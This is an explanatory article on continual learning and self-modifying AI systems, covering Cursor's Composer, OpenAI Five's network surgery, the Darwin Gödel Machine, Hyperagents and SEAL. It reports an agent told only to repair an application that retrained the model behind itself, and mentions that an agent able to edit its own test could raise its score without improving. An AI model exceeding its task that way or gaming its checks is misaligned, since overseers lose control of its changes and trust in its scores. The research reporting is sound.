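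Composer's loop has some protection against forgetting because it trains the model on its own answers. Shenfeld and colleagues found that this kind of training changes a model less, and causes less forgetting, than training on answers from elsewhere. Small changes can still add up, and a release every five hours would mean about 1,750 updates in a year.

Cursor can also tolerate a greater loss of skills unrelated to coding than most developers can. Cassano compares a model's weights to a storage drive with a fixed capacity, and wants to use all of it for software engineering inside Cursor. Few users would mind if Composer became worse at writing poetry, but the developer of a general-purpose assistant would have to treat the same change as a fault.

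Long training can also make a network worse at learning new things, which researchers call *loss of plasticity*. In *Loss of Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2024), Dohare and colleagues trained networks on long sequences of image-recognition tasks and on reinforcement learning problems. With standard methods, the networks gradually got worse at learning new tasks until they did no better than a shallow network.

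This can happen, for example, with units that output zero whenever their total input is negative. If earlier training has made a unit's input negative for every example, its output and gradient are always zero, so further updates don't change its incoming weights. The network still has the same architecture, but fewer of its units can learn. Dohare and colleagues kept networks able to learn with *continual backpropagation*, which regularly resets a small share of the least-used units to random values.

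Their networks were far smaller than Composer and learned long series of separate tasks, so the results don't show how soon a large language model would have the same problem, if at all. An A/B test after a few updates wouldn't show this either. To find out, developers would have to measure how quickly checkpoints from different stages of a long run learn the same new task.

### Testing each version

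A test result applies to the checkpoint that was tested. Cursor's automatic evaluations fit into a five-hour cycle, but many other tests do not. The card for Grok 4.6 covers coding, hacking, dangerous biology, attempts to get around the safeguards, and conversations about self-harm. Unless otherwise stated, SpaceXAI ran or commissioned these evaluations on the final released checkpoint. Outside companies ran many of the coding tests, and Cursor also describes extensive outside testing after the release.

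A developer that replaced such a model nearly five times a day would have to repeat all this work for every version or assume that the results still held. That assumption is risky because an update can change behaviour on tasks very different from the ones used to train it. Freezing the weights gives testers time to finish and lets the developer go back to a known checkpoint if the testers find a problem. Frequent releases also make a fault easier to trace to a recent change, because each update is small.

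### The argument over continual learning

Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, thinks it is strange to freeze a model after training. He and a former student, Khurram Javed, have founded Oak Lab to build agents that learn continuously from their own experience. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, they defend the big world hypothesis, which holds that the world is far more complex than any agent or simulator. They argue that an agent's knowledge is therefore always an approximation, which it has to keep updating as its circumstances change. They consider training on synthetic data "a big mistake" for the same reason. Sutton even objects to the term "continual learning", because people and animals always act and learn at the same time.

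Cursor's experience gives them some support. Its engineers could simulate a computer well but not a user, and training on real sessions improved a model that had already been trained extensively in simulation. But the simulated training had to come first, and it produced most of the model's ability. Grok 4.6 learned from a large amount of text written by other models and still became a strong coding model, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that synthetic data is a mistake.

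Sutton also says that catastrophic forgetting is "totally curable" with the ideas behind continual backpropagation. The 2024 study is weak support for this because it tested whether networks could keep learning new tasks, not whether they kept old skills. Resetting units could even cause forgetting if a unit that seems unused matters for an old task.

The big world hypothesis implies that something in the agent must keep changing, but that could be its context rather than its weights. The bandit networks and AdA adapted to new tasks with frozen weights, and a coding agent can read notes about a project that wasn't in its training data. Notes take effect on the next task and don't change the model for other users. A person can read and correct them, and deleting them restores the agent's earlier behaviour. Mirtaheri and colleagues cite further evidence for this approach, including a benchmark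 on which simply replaying past attempts could outperform purpose-built memory systems.

Relying on context also has drawbacks. The window is limited, so old and new experience have to share it, and the model has to process the notes again whenever it uses them. Some skills are also hard to write down. Cassano says that some of Cursor's tools behave in ways that are hard to describe briefly in a prompt, but that training can teach the model to use them well. Mirtaheri and colleagues also cite work by Fallah and colleagues (2026) in which weight updates did better than context on a task of following instructions under adversarial conditions.

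What the agent has to learn therefore determines how much needs to go into the weights. The layout of one database fits in a few pages of notes and is of no use to anyone else, so there is little reason to retrain a network on it. Skill at using notes helps in every session, so it is worth training into the weights, and Cursor does this before releasing its models. When Composer 2 nears the limit of its 200,000-token context, it summarizes its work and continues from the summary. Reinforcement learning rewards it for finishing the task, which teaches it both to write useful summaries and to follow them. It can then work through millions of tokens with its weights frozen.

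## OpenAI Five, the Darwin Gödel Machine and SEAL: who changes an agent's code, structure or weights

A training program usually changes a network's weights but not its layout, and Cursor's updates to Composer worked this way. With OpenAI Five, which plays the video game Dota 2, engineers also changed the layout repeatedly during training. More recent systems make some of their own changes. A coding agent called the Darwin Gödel Machine rewrites the program around its language model, and a language model called SEAL writes text that a training program uses to update SEAL's weights.

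### Surgery on OpenAI Five

In Dota 2, two teams of five players defend bases in opposite corners of a map, and a team wins by destroying the main building in the other base. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) describes a recurrent network trained with PPO, mostly in games against itself. Five copies of the network, with the same weights but separate hidden states, controlled the five characters on a team. At each step, the network received about 16,000 numbers describing the game and chose among at least 8,000 actions. It received a reward for winning and smaller rewards for things such as collecting resources.

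In April 2019, after nearly ten months of training, OpenAI Five beat the reigning world champions by two games to none. It then won 99.4 per cent of 7,257 games against the public, although 3,140 of those wins were games that the human teams abandoned.

During those months, the game's publisher released new versions, and the engineers gradually added characters, items and actions that they had left out at first. They also wanted a larger network. Restarting training after every change would have been too slow and expensive, so they moved the trained weights into a modified network and continued from there. They called this *surgery* and did it more than 20 times, about once every two weeks. They switched to one new version of the game only eight days before the match against the champions.

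The engineers wanted the new network to play as well as the old one from the start. When they changed only the layout, the new network had to give every action the same probability as before in every situation. Suppose part of a network multiplies an input of 2 by a weight of 3, giving a hidden unit a value of 6, and then multiplies this by 0.5 to give an output of 3. The engineers add a second hidden unit with a random incoming weight of −1.4 and an outgoing weight of 0. The new unit has a value of −2.8, but it adds −2.8 × 0 = 0 to the output, which is still 3.

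The next update can bring the new unit into use. The gradient for the outgoing weight is proportional to the unit's value, −2.8, so the weight moves away from zero if that would improve the training objective. Once the outgoing weight is nonzero, the incoming weight gets a gradient too. If the engineers had set both weights to zero, both gradients would have been zero and the unit would have stayed useless.

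The engineers added new inputs in a similar way. In October 2018, they gave the network timers for certain game events and set the weights on these inputs to zero. The timers had no effect at first, and training then increased the weights where the information helped.

The largest operation, in August 2018, doubled the recurrent part of the network from 2,048 to 4,096 units and raised the total number of weights from about 44 million to 157 million. Recurrent units feed into one another at every step, so random weights on the new units would have disturbed the old ones. If the new weights had all been zero, the new units would have been identical, and every update would have changed them in the same way. The engineers therefore used small random weights, making them as large as they could without noticeably reducing the agent's skill.

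No choice of starting weights could ensure that a new action wouldn't disrupt training. A hand-written script had controlled "buyback", which lets a player pay to bring a dead character back immediately. When the engineers handed this decision to the network all at once, the network made it badly, and the agent began to adapt its whole strategy to games in which both sides misused buyback. The engineers therefore introduced new actions in a small share of games and slowly raised the share to 100 per cent, going back a step whenever the agent's skill fell.

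With this method, the engineers usually couldn't remove parts of the network without changing its behaviour, so they left some obsolete inputs in place with constant values. Many attempted operations failed, and the engineers reversed them.

OpenAI Five took no part in these changes. Its actions moved characters and used items in the game but could not affect its own network. Engineers decided what to change, calculated the new weights outside the game and restarted the training program. Gradient updates then determined what the network did with its new units and inputs.

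### Training again from scratch

After the match, Berner and colleagues trained a new network, called Rerun, from random weights with the final architecture and version of the game. After two months, and with about a fifth of the computing OpenAI Five had used for gradient updates, Rerun won over 98 per cent of its games against the final OpenAI Five. It was still improving when they stopped training.

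The original agent had levelled off at a lower skill level, which suggests that repeated surgery does lasting harm. Its weights had adapted to old rules and a smaller network, and later training may not have undone all of this. But Rerun also had simpler training settings, which the engineers chose based on the first run, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of surgery.

Rerun used the design developed over those ten months, so it couldn't have come first. Berner and colleagues estimate that training from scratch after each of 20 major changes would have taken 40 months. Surgery was therefore useful while the design was still changing, but they see little need for it when developers know the final environment from the start.

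Software can also design a network. In *architecture search*, one network, the controller, proposes a layout for another. The training program builds the proposed network, trains it and measures its performance, which becomes the controller's reward. Policy-gradient updates then make the controller more likely to propose layouts that performed well. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) traces this method to Zoph and Le (2017). The controller designs only other networks, and its own layout stays as people set it. In the basic version, each proposed network starts with random weights, so it inherits none of the skill of earlier ones, whereas OpenAI Five kept its skill through each operation.

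### The Darwin Gödel Machine

An agent built on a language model has another part that can change, the ordinary program around the model, which consists of its prompts, memory, tools and control logic. Ren and colleagues call this program the *scaffold* and note that changes to it are typically faster and easier to reverse than changes to the weights. A coding agent can also change the scaffold, because the scaffold is code.

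In 2003, Jürgen Schmidhuber described the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that changes any part of its own code once it can prove that the change will bring more reward. Such proofs are practically impossible for real AI systems, so *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaced the proof with a test. The agent changes its own code, and a benchmark measures whether the new version works better.

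The Darwin Gödel Machine starts with one simple agent, made up of a frozen language model and a Python program with two tools. One runs commands, and the other views and edits files, but only whole files at a time. In each round, the surrounding software picks an agent from an archive. That agent examines the logs of its own test results, proposes a new feature and writes it into a copy of its own code. The software then tests the copy on coding tasks. If the copy can still edit code, it joins the archive, even if it scored worse than its parent. Otherwise the software discards it.

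The Darwin Gödel Machine is most likely to pick agents with high scores and few offspring, but it can pick any agent in its archive. The score therefore influences which versions have descendants without a gradient, as in Sam Ringer's dog-breeding comparison. The changes are less random than in breeding, though, because a language model proposes them after reading about specific failures.

After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50.0 per cent of tasks on SWE-bench, a set of faults in real software projects, compared with 20.0 per cent for the initial agent. In a separate run on Polyglot, which has programming tasks in several languages, the score rose from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent. The language models' weights did not change. The system's changes to the agent included adding tools to show selected lines of a file and replace a single passage, and having it make several attempts at a task, with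 a language model choosing the best one. Part of the gain may come from the extra computing used for these attempts.

Because the improvements are in the scaffold, they can work with a different model. Zhang, Hu and colleagues ran the SWE-bench search with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then replaced that model with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The newer model solved 19.0 per cent of tasks with the initial scaffold and 59.5 per cent with the evolved one. With o3-mini, the score rose from 23.0 to 33.0 per cent. The evolved SWE-bench agent also scored 28.9 per cent on Polyglot, higher than the initial agent, although the search had not used Polyglot tasks.

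### Without self-improvement or an archive

To test whether the system benefited from having improved agents make the later changes, the researchers ran a version in which the initial agent made every change. This version still kept an archive of increasingly capable agents, but did not use them to edit code. Its scores rose early and then levelled off. The full system did better on both benchmarks, so agents that had become better at coding were probably also better at modifying agents.

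Another version had no archive and always modified the latest agent that could still edit code. It also did worse than the full system, because one bad change made every later improvement harder. In the full SWE-bench run, the best agent's ancestors included two versions, from rounds 4 and 56, that scored below their parents. If the software had kept only immediate improvements, it would have discarded the lineage that led to the best agent.

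The language model and the search software stayed fixed throughout, so the agents couldn't change how the software managed the archive or picked parents. Zhang, Hu and colleagues envisage later versions that rewrite their own training code to produce a new language model, but they didn't try this. Even with a frozen model, one run on SWE-bench took about two weeks.

### Hyperagents: editing the improvement procedure

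The Darwin Gödel Machine also relied on a hand-written procedure for turning test results into instructions for the next change. A better coding agent could carry out these instructions more skilfully, but it couldn't alter the procedure. The method works for coding because the agent practises the same skill that it needs to modify itself, whereas getting better at writing poetry wouldn't make an agent better at editing its own code.

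*Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) puts the part that solves tasks and the part that makes improvements into one program, and lets the agent edit all of it. The improving part starts with little more than an instruction to modify any of the code. It can see earlier versions and their results, and it can change its own instructions, tools and memory for later rounds.

On Polyglot, the new system reached 26.7 per cent, similar to the Darwin Gödel Machine. The researchers also tested it on two tasks outside ordinary programming. In one, the agent predicted whether a conference had accepted a research paper. In the other, it wrote a reward function, which a separate program used to train a simulated four-legged robot. The agent's own weights stayed frozen while its reward function was used to change another network's weights. The agent practised by writing rewards for walking forward,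 and was then tested on writing one to make the robot raise its body as high as possible.

The table gives the median test score over five runs of each version. The paper review score is the share of correct predictions, and the robot task score measures how well the trained robot did.

| Version | Paper review | Robot reward |
|---|---|---|
| Initial agent | 0.0 | 0.060 |
| Hyperagents | 0.710 | 0.372 |
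| Hyperagents, initial improvement procedure throughout | 0.0 | 0.213 |
| Hyperagents, no archive | 0.0 | 0.116 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, original instructions | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, instructions adapted by hand | 0.590 | 0.348 |

The rise from 0 to 0.710 on paper review overstates the improvement, because the initial agent scored zero for not giving its answers in the required format. Judging by figures in one agent's notes, conferences had accepted about half of its practice papers, so random guesses in the right format would score about 0.5 on those. Hyperagents had higher medians than the hand-adapted Darwin Gödel Machine on both tasks, but the differences were not statistically significant. The results do support the more modest conclusion that the system could replace the engineering work people had to do to adapt the Darwin Gödel Machine to each new kind of task.

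On the robot task, Hyperagents almost always found rewards that made the robot jump, while the hand-adapted version often found rewards that only made it stand tall.

### Did it get better at improving?

A higher task score doesn't show whether the improvement procedure got better, so Zhang, Zhao and colleagues tested the procedure on a new task, grading solutions to Olympiad-level maths problems. They took agents from the paper and robot runs, froze their improvement procedures, and had them improve grading agents for 50 rounds. The median score reached 0.630 with these procedures but stayed at 0 with the initial one.

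Both parts of the agents had changed in those runs, so the researchers also transferred each part separately. The improvement procedure alone raised the median score by 0.620, and the task-solving part alone raised it by 0.100. This is good evidence that the earlier runs had produced a more useful way of making improvements. Part of the gain may still come from fixing simple faults, because the initial maths grader also scored zero for using the wrong format, and a procedure that reliably detects such faults would raise the score a lot.

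The system had built a program to track scores across versions and a memory file to store its conclusions. In one entry, it wrote that version 55 was the most accurate paper reviewer but rejected too many papers, while version 64 was better balanced, and proposed combining the two. In a later entry, it wrote that an attempted correction had gone too far, so the agent now accepted 94 per cent of papers. Frozen language models received these notes as context in later rounds.

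There is less evidence that the gains build on one another. When the researchers let the whole system keep changing for 200 rounds on maths grading, agents from earlier runs reached 0.640 and the initial agent 0.610, a difference that was not statistically significant. The researchers accept that their results don't establish self-accelerating improvement.

Several parts remained outside the agent's control: the language model, the tasks, the scoring, the number of rounds and, in the main experiments, the rule for picking parents. That rule gives each agent a weight, and its chance of being picked is proportional to the weight:

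weight = 1 / (1 + e^(−10 × (score − midpoint))) × 1 / (1 + number of offspring)

The midpoint is the average of the three best scores so far. If it is 0.5, an agent that scores 0.5 and already has four offspring gets a weight of 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10. An agent that scores 0.3 but has no offspring gets about 0.12, so the software is slightly more likely to pick the weaker agent. In a preliminary experiment, the researchers let the system modify this selection rule as well. They kept the scoring fixed partly for safety, since an agent that could edit its own test could raise its score without getting better.

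Other researchers have improved the search while still changing only the scaffold. In *Mendel Gödel Machine*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) let an agent compare its attempts at different tasks, or its own and another agent's attempts at the same task, before editing its code. With Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a frozen language model, the score on 60 Polyglot tasks rose from 50.8 to 93.2 per cent. An earlier method that used one failed attempt at a time reached 77.9 per cent with the same number of tests and edits. On a harder set of software repairs that neither search had used, the new agent solved 26.7 per cent of tasks, compared with 16.7 per cent for the initial agent and 13.3 per cent for the agent from the earlier method. Liu and colleagues had the budget for only a few independent runs, so the size of the advantage is uncertain.

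### SEAL: writing the data for a weight update

None of these coding agents changed the weights of its own language model. Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025) gave a model partial control over how its own weights change in *Self-Adapting Language Models*. Their method, SEAL, trains a language model to write a *self-edit*, which consists of training data for the model, instructions for the training, or both. A separate program carries out the gradient updates.

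One use of SEAL is to store the facts from a passage in the model's weights, so that the model can later answer questions without seeing the passage. Training on the passage alone hardly helps, so SEAL has the model read the passage and write out what follows from it. For example, from a passage about a bridge that opened in 1932, the model might write that the bridge already existed when the Second World War began.

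The method has two nested loops. In the inner loop, the training program makes a copy of the model, trains a small set of added weights on the self-edit and tests the copy on questions about the passage. The score measures how useful the self-edit was. In the outer loop, the program compares several self-edits for the same passage and trains the original model to write more like the best one. The model thus learns to write material that it can learn facts from.

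The outer loop is a simple form of reinforcement learning. The model's action is to write a self-edit, and the reward is 1 if the program keeps the self-edit and 0 otherwise. With these rewards and no baseline, failed self-edits contribute nothing to the policy gradient, so the update amounts to supervised training on the successful ones. The researchers also tried PPO and the group-based method that DeepSeek used, but found the training unstable.

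The rewards depend on the model's current weights, because a self-edit that helps one version may not help a later one. The program therefore has to test new self-edits with the current model instead of reusing old scores. This takes a lot of computation, since every reward requires a short training run. Each round used 50 passages, five self-edits per passage and three training runs per self-edit, or 750 runs in total, and took about six hours on two high-end graphics processors.

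Zweiger and colleagues tested a model with 7 billion weights after two rounds. The table shows the share of questions it answered correctly without the passage, after training on one passage at a time or on 200 passages together.

| Training text | One passage | 200 passages |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.7% | 32.7% |
| Passage only | 33.5% | 32.2% |
| Passage and the model's own text, before reinforcement learning | 39.7% | 41.0% |
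| Passage and text by GPT-4.1 | 46.3% | 39.4% |
| Passage and the model's own text, after reinforcement learning | 47.0% | 43.8% |

Reinforcement learning made the model's self-edits, the text it writes for its own training, more useful. They became about as good as text from the much larger GPT-4.1 for single passages and better for 200 passages. They also tended to become more detailed. Asking for longer self-edits helped even without reinforcement learning, so length may explain part of the gain. But reinforcement learning improved the results by a similar amount when the researchers had already asked for longer text.

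In another test, the model had to configure its own training for visual puzzles. It saw a few solved examples and chose how to make more from them, for instance by rotating or flipping them. It also chose the learning rate and the number of passes through the data. The researchers tested five self-edits on each of eight new puzzles. After reinforcement learning, 29 of the 40 self-edits (72.5 per cent) led to a correct answer, compared with 20 per cent before. The researchers had selected puzzles that the small model could solve with good settings, and a configuration designed by people succeeded on all eight. The experiment shows that the model learned to choose better settings, but it is weak evidence of how well the model would do on puzzles in general.

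### What SEAL controls and what it forgets

A self-edit is close to an action that changes the model's own weights, but the model can't set any particular weight. It writes text or settings, and the training program calculates the gradients. *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026) points out that a self-edit could in principle be any program, including one that changes the scaffold. In SEAL, it can contain only training data and settings, and people specify the update method in advance. People also supplied the questions used to calculate the reward, so SEAL can't yet learn from passages without them.

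The updates can damage earlier knowledge. Zweiger and colleagues gave the model a series of passages, updated it after each one and tested it again on all the earlier passages. Its accuracy on these gradually fell, though it never collapsed completely. The reward had depended only on answers to questions about the new passage, so reinforcement learning had not favoured self-edits that protected old knowledge. The researchers suggest adding a penalty for forgetting.

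This may be consistent with the finding by Shenfeld and colleagues that models forget less when they train on their own answers, because SEAL writes its text with the passage in view but trains on that text without the passage. The model may have given the same sentences a much lower probability without the passage, so learning them could require a larger change.

The Darwin Gödel Machine's scaffold edits don't have this problem, because each new version is a separate copy of the code and the old versions remain in the archive. A new tool can still break an old one, but a person can compare the two versions line by line and restore the earlier code. Developers can also restore old weights from a checkpoint, but they can't tell from the changed weights which facts the model has lost.

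### Retraining without instructions, and work on successors

SEAL changes weights because its designers built it to. Irregular's *Agentic Self-Modification in Open-Weights Systems*, published in September 2026, describes a coding agent that was instructed only to repair an application but retrained the language model behind both the application and itself.

Language models also help build later models. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) describes agents that do research tasks for the company, such as monitoring training runs. An agent that writes code for a new model may greatly affect that model, but the new model is a separate system with its own weights, and the agent's own weights and scaffold do not change. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, by contrast, the edited program is the agent that runs in a later round, when it may edit itself again.

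The boundary is less clear when a company keeps training the same model after release, as Cursor did with Composer. If such a model wrote part of its training program, that code would affect the next update to the model's own weights. The model would have a role in its training that OpenAI Five never had, even if people still reviewed the code, started the training and decided whether to release the result.
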